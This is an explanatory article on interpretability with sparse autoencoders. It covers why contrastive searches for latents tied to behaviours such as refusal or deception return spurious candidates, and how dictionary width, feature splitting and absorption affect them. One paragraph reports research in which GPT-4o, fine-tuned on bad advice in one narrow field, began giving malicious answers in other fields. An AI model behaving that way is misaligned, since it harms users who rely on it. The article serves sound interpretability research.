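# Candidate features in wide sparse autoencoders: why spurious hits appear and how to filter them

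## What a sparse autoencoder dictionary is and what a candidate feature claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to read a language model's internal activity. It takes the vector of numbers at one point in the model's computation and rewrites it as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, responds to some kinds of text and stays at zero on the rest. To find where a model represents refusal, deception or multi-step reasoning, researchers can search the dictionary for latents that respond when the behaviour is present. The latents that score well are candidates, but many usually turn out to be spurious, partly because of how the search works and partly because of how people build the dictionary.

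### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) summarises the 2021 framework of Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues, in which an attention layer turns the vector $x_i$ into $x_i + \sum_h h(x_i)$, where each $h$ is one attention head. The feed-forward layer after it adds its own output in the same way. Because layers add to the vector, a later layer can use what an earlier layer added. *Talking Heads* traces this in two language models, where some layers write information into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read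 it.

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than a model has things to keep track of. Two hypotheses, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took as the starting point for their work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, explain how it copes. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) gives the standard version as a formula,

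$$x(t) = \sum_i v_i\, f_i(t),$$

where $t$ is the input, the $v_i$ are nearly orthogonal vectors, there are many more terms than dimensions, and each $f_i$ is zero on most inputs. (The paper itself argues that some features need several dimensions, which a single latent cannot supply.) The cost of the arrangement is interference: a reading along one direction picks up a little of the others. In small trained networks, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that this cost becomes worth paying as features grow sparser, presumably because features that are rarely active seldom collide.

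### From activation to sparse code and back

Researchers train SAEs to undo the packing. A classic autoencoder compresses its input through a much smaller hidden layer. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) explains in its primer that an SAE's hidden layer can be larger than the input, but only a few of that layer's entries can be nonzero at a time.

Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ dimensions and $n$ for the number of latents. The encoder measures $x$ along $n$ learned directions, adds a bias to each reading and sets negative results to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

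$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The vector $z$ is the sparse code, and latent $j$ is active, or fires, when $z_j > 0$. The decoder then builds an approximation of the original activation by adding up one direction $d_j$ per active latent, each in proportion to its activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j\, d_j.$$

Training adjusts all of these weights on a large body of text to make a loss small. In the version of Templeton and colleagues the loss, averaged over the text, is

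$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \lVert d_j\rVert.$$

The squared reconstruction error favors accurate reconstructions, the second term favors few, small activations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The factor $\lVert d_j\rVert$ is needed because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $z_j$ and lengthening $d_j$ to match, without changing the reconstruction.

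In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the sparsity penalty with a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and zeroes the rest. The loss is then reconstruction error alone. This lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly, and it avoids the penalty's tendency to push every positive activation towards zero. They used this method to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

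A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the activation have 4 dimensions and the dictionary 8 latents. The decoder directions $d_1$ to $d_4$ are the coordinate axes, and the other four are

$$d_5=\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad d_6=\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad d_7=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad d_8=\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

All eight have length 1. Eight directions cannot all be at right angles to each other in four dimensions, and here each axis has a dot product of $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}$ with each of $d_5$ to $d_8$. Suppose the model represents two features at once, one with strength 3 along $d_2$ and one with strength 2 along $d_5$. The activation is then $3d_2 + 2d_5 = (1,4,1,1)$.

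Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each of the same eight directions. The results are 1, 4, 1, 1, 3.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5. The 4 on latent 2 is the true value of 3 plus 1 of interference from $d_5$. With biases of −1 on the first four latents and −1.5 on the last four, ReLU leaves $z = (0,3,0,0,2,0,0,0)$. The decoder then returns $(1,4,1,1)$, so the error is 0 and the penalty is $5\lambda$. The four axes could also reproduce this activation, but that would take four active latents and a penalty of $7\lambda$, so the two-latent code has the lower loss.

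The same biases do worse on other inputs. If only the feature along $d_2$ is present, again with strength 3, latent 2 fires at 2 and the squared error is 1. A real encoder uses one set of weights for all text, so some error like this always remains.

### Latents and features

In the toy case, latent 2 matches a feature because the example gives both the same direction. Nobody has a list of features to compare latents against in a real model. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between the two terms. A latent is a learned component of the SAE, an encoder paired with a decoder direction. A feature is a property of the model's representations or behaviour that a latent may capture. Other papers use the terms more loosely. Templeton and colleagues call the units of their SAE "features", while Gao and colleagues call them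 "latents". A reader who sees "we found a deception feature" should check whether the writer has found a latent or a feature.

The match can fail in several ways. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs recover a unique and complete list of indivisible features in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many latents split into simpler ones. For instance, a latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries also had latents for information that smaller ones missed altogether. Retraining an SAE from a different random start also gives a partly different dictionary.

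Even calling two latents "the same" is ambiguous, because the encoder decides when a latent fires and the decoder decides what it adds to the reconstruction. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that neither constrains the other. Two latents from different SAEs can share a decoder direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have orthogonal decoder directions, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly.

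### The contrastive search

The usual search starts from two sets of prompts, one in which the behaviour occurs and one in which it does not. The researcher runs both sets through the model and the SAE, reduces each latent's activations over the tokens of a prompt to one number, and averages that number over each set. The difference between the two averages is the latent's score. The researcher then ranks all the latents in the dictionary by score, reads the text on which the top few fire, and names those latents.

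Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched this way for the reason GPT-4o began to give malicious answers in other fields after it was fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow field. They ran the same 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, ranked 2.1 million latents by the rise in average activation, and took the top 1,000 as candidates. They then steered the model with each candidate by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations, and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled the behaviour. Only the top of such a ranking tends to matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar comparison on four models, in which between 7 and 27% of latents shifted at all and a small fraction of those made up most of the total shift.

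The scoring rule affects what comes out on top. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, compared reasoning with non-reasoning text. They took each latent's maximum over the tokens of a text and ranked latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d_j = \frac{\bar a_j^{\,\text{with}} - \bar a_j^{\,\text{without}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

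They kept the top 100. Dividing by the spread keeps latents with large but erratic activations from outranking steady ones. Taking the maximum makes the score less sensitive to the length of the text, but it also lets a latent that fires on a single word score as well as one that tracks a whole passage. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, scores a pair of contrasting stories by the single latent whose average activation differs most between them, on the reasoning that this latent most likely captures the distinction. However, some latent will always differ most, even if none captures the distinction.

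Labels are also easy to produce. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each latent with the five distinct tokens that activated it most strongly across about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text. This method labeled 99.0% of the 131,072 latents, and the rest had never fired. A readable label is therefore no evidence that a latent is a good candidate. The label also describes only the latent's strongest activations, not its ordinary activity.

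### Three claims behind one name

Suppose the top latent is labelled "refusal". The weakest interpretation is that it fired more on the refused prompts in this data set than on the others. A stronger one is that the same would hold for new prompts. The strongest is that the model uses what the latent represents when it refuses, so changing it would change the model's behaviour.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses a different term for each level of evidence. A latent that ranks high on a development set is a "candidate". It becomes "validated" if it stays selective on separate data and against matched controls, including latents with similar firing rates. It becomes "causal" only if interventions show that a later part of the model relies on it. Papers on language models would be easier to read if they also used separate terms for these levels.

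Testing a latent on new data does not settle what it responds to. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), groups of latents selected for nouns, verbs and other word classes stayed stable on held-out text. But they also partly tracked particular words, positions and annotation habits, so the grammatical labels described them only in part.

Showing that a model uses a latent, and not only that the latent correlates with a concept, takes a different kind of experiment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains this with Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are observing, intervening, and reasoning about what would have happened in a single case. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. If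 changing them changes the refusal rate, the layer has an effect under the conditions of the test. Neither result establishes that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it would hold up against new jailbreaks. On this ladder, correlations in old and new prompts are both observations, so finding the same correlation in more prompts cannot show that the model uses the latent.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe a case where Google's Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting the top-ranked latent for the task to zero barely changed that probability. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, so on this prompt that latent had been making the right answer less likely. They picked the example afterwards, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are, but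 their general argument does not depend on it. Natural prompts reveal how the output responds only to the variation they produce, and an intervention can move the activations in a direction that natural prompts never do. Two models could therefore agree on every observed prompt and still respond differently to the intervention.

A causal result for a group of latents does not establish what each member does. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a contrastive search for latents that respond to off-topic answers returned 26, about half of which had effect sizes near zero or negative. Switching off all 26 together reduced the model's tendency to correct itself, but this does not show that each one detects off-topic answers.

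### Where spurious hits come from

A spurious hit is a candidate whose score comes from something other than the feature it is named after. This can happen in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

Some spurious hits are sampling accidents. Many latents fire rarely and prompt sets are often small, so two or three prompts can give a latent a high score by luck. Searching thousands of latents makes such hits more likely. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that correlating latents with task labels suffers badly from this problem, and that reading top examples, scoring automatic explanations and intervening on latents do not control the share of false discoveries either. These hits can be filtered by requiring a latent to fire on a minimum number of independent prompts, rescoring it on resampled data (the bootstrap), rescoring it with each prompt left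 out in turn, and rerunning the whole search with shuffled labels to count the hits that arise by chance.

The two sets of prompts usually differ in more than the behaviour, and a latent may respond to one of these other differences, called a confound. Ma and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning is full of words such as "Wait", "But" and "Let". A latent that detects "Wait" will therefore separate reasoning from other text very well. They also give a reason to expect such latents. In a simplified model where reasoning consists of one stable cue plus variation spread over many dimensions, the sparsity penalty tends to preserve the cue and suppresses the rest exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Resampling does not help, because every resample contains the same confound. A better-matched comparison can help, as can checking that the effect has the same sign across prompt families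 (groups that share a template, topic or source), leaving out whole families, and planting the suspect words in text without the behaviour.

Sometimes the pattern is a **dictionary artefact**, meaning that it comes from how the SAE divides up what the network represents. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents would cover these, with two active for a blue square. Nine latents, one per combination, need only one active at a time, so they incur a lower sparsity penalty. In that dictionary, a search for "blue" whose prompts happen to feature squares will return the blue-square latent, and the researcher will mislabel it "blue".

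Fixing the number of active latents causes another distortion. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that any new latent that switches on must force another off. In the toy dictionary with $k=2$, the activation $(1,4,1,1)$ switches on latents 2 and 5, which have the largest readings. Adding a third feature of strength 4 along $d_4$ changes the activation to $(1,4,1,5)$, and the largest readings are now 5 and 5.5, on latents 4 and 5. Latent 2 switches off although its feature is as strong as before, so a contrastive search would wrongly indicate that the feature had disappeared. More prompts of the same kind would repeat the error. To check for it, one can look for the same effect in dictionaries with a different width, random initialization or sparsity rule.

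## Why a wider dictionary always offers more promising candidates

Sampling accidents and dictionary artefacts both become more common as a dictionary gets wider. Searching more latents means making more comparisons, so more latents score well by luck. Training a wider dictionary also produces different latents, many of them narrower versions of those in a smaller one. Both effects lengthen the list of promising candidates, even when the model represents nothing relevant to the behaviour.

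### The arithmetic of chance

Suppose no latent in the dictionary is related to the behaviour. The researcher can still score every live latent and convert each score to a p-value, the probability that an unrelated latent would score at least as high by chance. Latents that never fire are excluded because they cannot score. If the researcher keeps every latent with a p-value below a threshold $p$, each live latent has probability $p$ of being kept, so the expected number of false hits among $m$ live latents is $mp$. At a threshold of 0.001, that is about 33 false hits if the dictionary has 32,768 live latents and about 1,049 if it has 1,048,576.

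Researchers usually look at the top of a ranking, so it also matters how high the luckiest latent gets. Let $z$ be a latent's average difference between the two conditions, divided by the standard error of that average. Without a real effect, $z$ follows roughly a normal curve, whose tail shrinks about as fast as $e^{-z^2/2}$. About one latent in $m$ lies beyond the point where $m\,e^{-z^2/2} = 1$, which gives

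$$z_{\max} \approx \sqrt{2\ln m}.$$

This shortcut overestimates the largest null score by 0.4 to 0.5 at the relevant widths, but it correctly shows that the score keeps rising with width, though very slowly.

To convert $z$ into an effect size, suppose the data are $n$ matched pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair showing the behaviour and the other not. Cohen's $d$ for pairs is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so $z = d\sqrt{n}$. With 40 pairs, the highest-scoring useless latent has a $d$ of about $z_{\max}/6.3$. The table gives the median of the largest null score, assuming independent latents.

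| Live latents | Expected false hits at $p = 0.001$ | $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ | Median largest null $z$ | The same score as $d$ in 40 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 3.72 | 3.20 | 0.51 |
| 32,768 | 33 | 4.56 | 4.09 | 0.65 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,049 | 5.27 | 4.84 | 0.76 |
| 12,000,000 | 12,000 | 5.71 | 5.30 | 0.84 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a $d$ of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. The table slightly understates $d$ because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same 40 pairs. Allowing for that raises the two middle values to about 0.73 and 0.90. A latent with an apparently large effect in 40 pairs may therefore be only the highest-scoring of a million useless ones.

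A real latent has to outrank the null latents that score high by chance. If its true $d$ is 0.5, it will get a $z$ of about 3.2 in 40 pairs. About 26 null latents will typically rank above it in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, and about 820 in a dictionary of a million. A moderate number of extra prompts solves this. The real latent matches the best null latent at about 67 pairs in the smaller dictionary and 94 in the larger one, so a dictionary 32 times as wide needs only 40% more data.

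### Shortlists of fixed length

A threshold can return no candidates, but keeping the top 100 latents always returns 100, even if none has a real effect. In that case, the hundredth latent will have a $z$ of about 2.7 in a dictionary of 32,768 and about 3.7 in a dictionary of a million. The wider dictionary's list looks better at every rank, although both lists contain only chance results.

The same is true of the single top latent in CE-Bench. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, includes a test that selects a latent in the same way but then trains a simple classifier on it. All the evidence comes from the classifier's accuracy.

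Selection also inflates the scores of latents that do have a real effect. An observed score is the true effect plus noise, and a latent near the top of a long ranking probably got there with the help of favourable noise. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose that true effects across the dictionary follow a normal curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 40 pairs the noise has a variance of $1/40 = 0.025$, against $0.1^2 = 0.01$ for the true effects. The best estimate of a latent's true effect is then

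$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.025} \approx 0.29$$

times its observed effect. The top latent of 32,768 would typically show a $d$ of 0.77 and have a true one of 0.22. The top latent of a million would show 0.91 and have 0.26. The wider dictionary does contain a slightly better latent, but of the 0.14 gained in the observed score only 0.04 is real.

The remedy is to measure the effect on prompts that were not used to select the candidates. Guo and colleagues select their candidates on 7,063 prompts and make every later estimate on another 1,755. Scores from the selection prompts can still be used to rank latents, but they should not be reported as the size of the effect.

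### Hits that arrive in clusters

The latents in a dictionary are not independent. Many respond to the same words or topics, so a chance pattern in the prompts can raise the scores of several at once. This dependence changes how false hits are distributed between searches, but not their expected number, which is the sum of the individual probabilities whether or not the latents are related.

With the same 32,768 useless latents and threshold of 0.001, 19 searches in 20 will return between about 22 and 44 false hits if the latents are independent. If the latents instead come in 1,024 groups of 32, and the members of a group always fire together, the average is still 33. But 36% of searches return no false hits, 37% return exactly 32, and 27% return 64 or more. The largest null $z$ falls from about 4.1 to 3.2 because the search makes only 1,024 distinct comparisons.

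Real dictionaries lie somewhere between these two cases, so $mp$ is a good guide to the average search but not to any particular one. If thirty high-scoring latents with related labels fire on the same few prompts, they are one observation, though they are easy to mistake for thirty confirmations of the same finding.

### Nominal and live width

Fewer latents can score than a dictionary's nominal width suggests, because some are dead. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. They called a latent dead if it did not fire on any of 10 million sample tokens. Roughly 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, so a 32-fold increase in nominal width increased live width about 11-fold. At a threshold of 0.001,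 the expected number of false hits rises from about 1,000 in the smallest dictionary to about 12,000 in the largest.

*ELROND* (2026) reports the same pattern for a very different kind of data, gradients from an image-generating model. Its SAEs, all trained on the same 50,000 gradients for the concept "monster", ranged from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. The number of latents in use rose only from 1,497 to 9,228, so the share of the dictionary in use fell from 73% to 14%.

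Dead latents are harmless in a search, but whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens would usually look dead in a sample of 10 million, yet it could still fire on one of the researcher's prompts. An estimate of false hits should therefore be based on the number of latents that fire at least once in the search itself. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents. If it does, future dictionaries of the same nominal width will produce more false hits.

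### One concept, many latents

As well as adding new latents, a wider dictionary can split one latent from a narrower dictionary into several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found one GPT-2 latent for weekdays in a dictionary of 768 latents, and separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in a dictionary of 49,152. The direction of the weekday latent was close to the average of the directions for the individual days.

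Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". They note that both are easy to identify and that a pair may be more useful than a single latent, depending on the purpose.

For a contrastive search, though, splitting weakens the signal. Suppose 40 prompts about San Francisco divide evenly among eleven latents, and that each latent fires at the same strength on its own share of the prompts and never on the matched controls. Each latent then fires on a fraction $q = 1/11$ of the prompts, and its score is

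$$z = \sqrt{\frac{nq}{1-q}} = \sqrt{\frac{40}{10}} = 2.$$

About 2% of useless latents score higher than that by luck, or more than 20,000 in a dictionary of a million. The single latent in the smaller dictionary, which fires on nearly every prompt, would score far above these chance results. So the wider dictionary offers more candidates, but the genuine ones rank lower.

### Why splitting happens

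The sparsity penalty is one cause, for the same reason that it favours a blue-square latent over separate ones for colour and shape. In the toy dictionary of the previous section, reproducing the activation $(1,4,1,1)$ took two latents, with a penalty of $5\lambda$. One extra latent pointing in the activation's direction could reproduce it with a penalty of $\sqrt{19}\,\lambda \approx 4.36\lambda$. Given enough spare latents, the penalty is lowest when the dictionary memorises combinations.

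*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the dictionary is so wide that one of the best possible solutions has a separate entry for every data point. Karvonen and colleagues similarly note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything. A search through such a dictionary would find latents that fire only on the behaviour prompts, but none of them would fire on a new prompt.

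However, splitting need not go that far. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* also describes a dictionary of 30 latents trained on points arranged in a cross. Four latents, one for each arm, are enough for an optimal solution, and the other 26 cannot improve it. How far splitting goes depends on the shape of the data as well as the width of the dictionary.

The shape matters most where a feature has more than one dimension. A latent has one decoder direction and can only reproduce points along a line. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature that fills out part of a $D$-dimensional space at distance $t$ from the origin. If the SAE may use at most $k$ latents at a time to represent it, with $k$ smaller than $D$, then reproducing every point to within an error $\varepsilon$ takes at least

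$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(D-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. A circle shows what this means. With one latent active at a time and no negative activations, it takes 32 directions to get within 10% of the radius everywhere on the circle, and 63 to get within 5%. If two latents can combine freely, with either sign, two directions are enough for the whole circle.

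Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the typical range of active latents per token, far more than the two dimensions of a circle, so the bound forces splitting only if other features use up nearly all of those latents. Dalili and Mahdavi have a second argument that does not need a tight limit on active latents. Reaching the point $(1,1)$ with latents along the two axes incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a single diagonal latent incurs $1.41\lambda$. Adding directions therefore lowers the loss even when two would reconstruct everything. They prove this for the penalty on total activation, assuming the best possible activations for each input, and say that it does not automatically carry over to TopK encoders.

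They also give an example from a real model, Mistral-7B, in which the activations for the names of the months form a ring. Moving an activation around the ring changes which month or day the model predicts. They selected 77 latents of an ordinary SAE for their response to month names, and the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the activation on those words. A search that compares texts with and without dates could return dozens of these latents, all with a real connection to months, but no single latent would represent months on its own.

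### Absorption

Feature absorption is harder to recognise than feature splitting. In absorption, a general latent fails to fire on certain inputs because a more specific latent fires in its place. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B that fires on most words beginning with "s" but not on "short". Another latent, which responds to the word "short" in its various forms, fires there instead.

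They tested whether the second latent carries the information about the first letter. Its decoder direction lines up only weakly with the direction of a classifier trained to detect an initial "s". The cosine similarity is 0.12, about a fifth of the value for the general latent, but the second latent fires about five times as strongly on "short", which makes up the difference. Switching it off had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to spell the word. After they removed the part of its direction that points along the classifier's, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

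Sparsity explains this too. The word "short" always begins with "s", so separate latents for the word and the letter would both have to fire. A latent for "short" whose direction includes the "s" component can represent both by itself at a lower penalty, just like the diagonal latent for $(1,1)$. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small simulation with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When they made one feature occur only alongside another, the general latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

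The rate of absorption rose with both width and sparsity in the SAEs measured, presumably because a wider dictionary has more specific latents that can take over from a general one. Every language-model SAE tested showed some absorption. The measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent dominates.

Absorption can make a search rank the wrong latent first. For example, a dictionary might have a general latent for refusals and a specific one for refusals about weapons, which fires in place of the general one on those prompts. If most of the refused prompts concern weapons, the specific latent will rank first and the general one may seem irrelevant. If most concern other topics, the order would be reversed. Training can reduce absorption. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven kinds of SAE and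 found the least absorption in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size together.

### New latents and repeated ones

To see how much of a wider dictionary is new, Bussmann and Leask compared the decoder directions of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents. They called a latent in the larger dictionary "novel" if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was at most 0.7, and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of 0.35, fired on words like "suggest" and "note".

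When each latent was added to the smaller dictionary on its own, 628 of the 657 novel latents reduced the reconstruction error. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 increased it, because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already supplied. Adding all the novel latents together lowered the error by almost 10%.

The division is rough. Nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also reduced the error, and Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary. The dictionaries are also tiny by current standards. But the result suggests that more than half of the larger dictionary's latents re-encoded, in finer or sparser form, what the smaller one already had. These repeated latents tend to respond to related inputs, so they are a likely source of the clusters described above.

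Templeton and colleagues also found latents with no counterpart in a narrower SAE. The two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake latents near their San Francisco latents, but the smallest SAE had nothing nearby that seemed related to earthquakes.

### Wider dictionaries and reliability

A latent with a convincing label may still miss many of the texts it should fire on. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activate it and asked a language model to write 10 more of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

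In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B from Google's Gemma Scope collection, average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. The decline remained after adjusting for how often latents fire. It also appeared, at widths from 4,000 to 65,000, in all seven kinds of SAE tested, including the Matryoshka SAEs that do well on absorption.

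Poorly written test passages could have produced low scores, so human judges examined 62 passages that failed to activate the latent being tested. The judges could not distinguish 79% of these from genuine examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent. Even among the 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in one of the million-latent dictionaries, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages.

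A drop from about 0.93 to 0.86 is modest, since the average latent would miss about six of 40 suitable prompts instead of three. But these averages leave out most of the latents in the wide dictionaries. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and those that fired on fewer than 90% of their own passages when the passages were cut to ten tokens either side of the activating word. The second test excluded 51% of the latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million.

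The figure for the widest dictionaries therefore describes only about a fifth of the latents examined, and probably the most reliable fifth. In 112 smaller SAEs, excluding latents with the same test raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the excluded latents may be good ones that need a longer context, as a latent for deception or multi-step reasoning might, but the study cannot distinguish these from erratic ones. A contrastive search ranks all of them, so a candidate from a million-latent dictionary is more likely than not to be of a kind whose sensitivity nobody has measured.

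### What narrow dictionaries miss

The narrowest dictionary isn't necessarily the safest choice, because it may not contain the right latent. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in their largest SAE. They also checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often its name occurred in the training text. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have a 50% chance of containing a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

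The model may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be specified by combining a latent for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York State. A search that ranks latents one at a time will miss this combination and return the closest single latent, which the researcher may then name after the missing concept. Narrow dictionaries can also merge different features. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) list merging, splitting and absorption as errors that sparse reconstruction can favour even when the true features are known.

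For rare behaviours, a wide dictionary may be the only one worth searching, but it requires more pairs. With a million live latents, a true effect of 0.5 matches the score of the best useless latent at 94 pairs. With 12 million, the extra comparisons raise that number to about 113. Splitting raises it more, because a latent that fires on one prompt in eleven would need about 280 pairs in the larger dictionary, unless the researcher writes prompts narrow enough to activate it every time.

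The researcher can also search fewer latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* examined only 512 highly active latents and selected 129 of them with a formal method that aimed to keep false discoveries to 10%. At a threshold of 0.001, 512 useless latents would produce a false hit in fewer than half of all searches. Searching a subset lowers the risk of false hits only if the researcher picks it without looking at how its members score on the behaviour. Keeping only the most active latents also discards the rare ones, which were the reason for using a wide dictionary.

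## Set up the comparison and require a minimum support

A researcher can search fewer latents by keeping only those that respond in at least a set number of prompts, regardless of condition. Before counting responses, the researcher must decide which prompts to compare, which tokens to read and what counts as a separate observation. Deciding after seeing the scores would amount to running several searches and reporting the best one.

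### Matched pairs and loose groups

Matched pairs, in which the two prompts are as alike as possible apart from the behaviour, remove many confounds of vocabulary and style. Two loose groups, such as worked solutions and direct answers, are the easiest comparison to assemble but introduce these confounds.

Matching also reduces noise. Suppose a latent's activation has variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts, and its activations on the two prompts in a pair have correlation $\rho$. The average difference over $n$ pairs then has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$, compared with $2\sigma^2/n$ for two unrelated groups of $n$ prompts. If $\rho$ is 0.8, 40 pairs give as precise an estimate as two unrelated groups of 200 prompts.

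Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, used matching to isolate one difference at a time. They studied wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two small Gemma 3 models, and presented each question in three templates and up to four answer orders. To find latents that respond to the letter of the correct answer, they compared versions of a question that differed only in answer order. These versions share the same topic and difficulty, so neither can produce a difference between them.

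The two sides of a pair still differ in anything that changes along with the behaviour. If every refused request mentions something harmful and no answered request does, a latent for harmful content will score as well as one for refusal. To separate the two, the researcher needs some harmful requests that the model answers or some harmless ones that it refuses. Extra comparison groups can also help. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) ranks latents by the average of their contrasts with two comparison groups. With an average, however, a very large difference from one group can make up for a small difference from the other.

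The numbers from here on come from an invented example. A researcher is looking for refusal latents in a dictionary of 32,768 live latents, using 40 matched pairs of prompts. Each pair has one request that the model refuses and a similar one that it answers. The pairs form 8 families of 5, and each family has its own topic and template. A latent "responds" in a pair if its activation differs between the two prompts. Exactly 1,500 latents respond in 10 pairs each, and all the others respond in fewer.

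### Which tokens to read

A prompt has many tokens, but the score needs one number per latent per prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used a single position, the last token before the model's answer. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* averaged over all the tokens of the model's reply, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues took the maximum over a stretch of text.

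Averaging over a text dilutes a latent that fires strongly on one important word, while the maximum tends to rise with the length of the text because a longer text offers more chances to fire. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in 39% of 50-token texts and in 87% of 200-token texts. Refusals are often short, so taking the maximum over the model's replies would make many unrelated latents seem to respond to answering rather than refusing. Reading the same number of tokens in both conditions avoids this problem.

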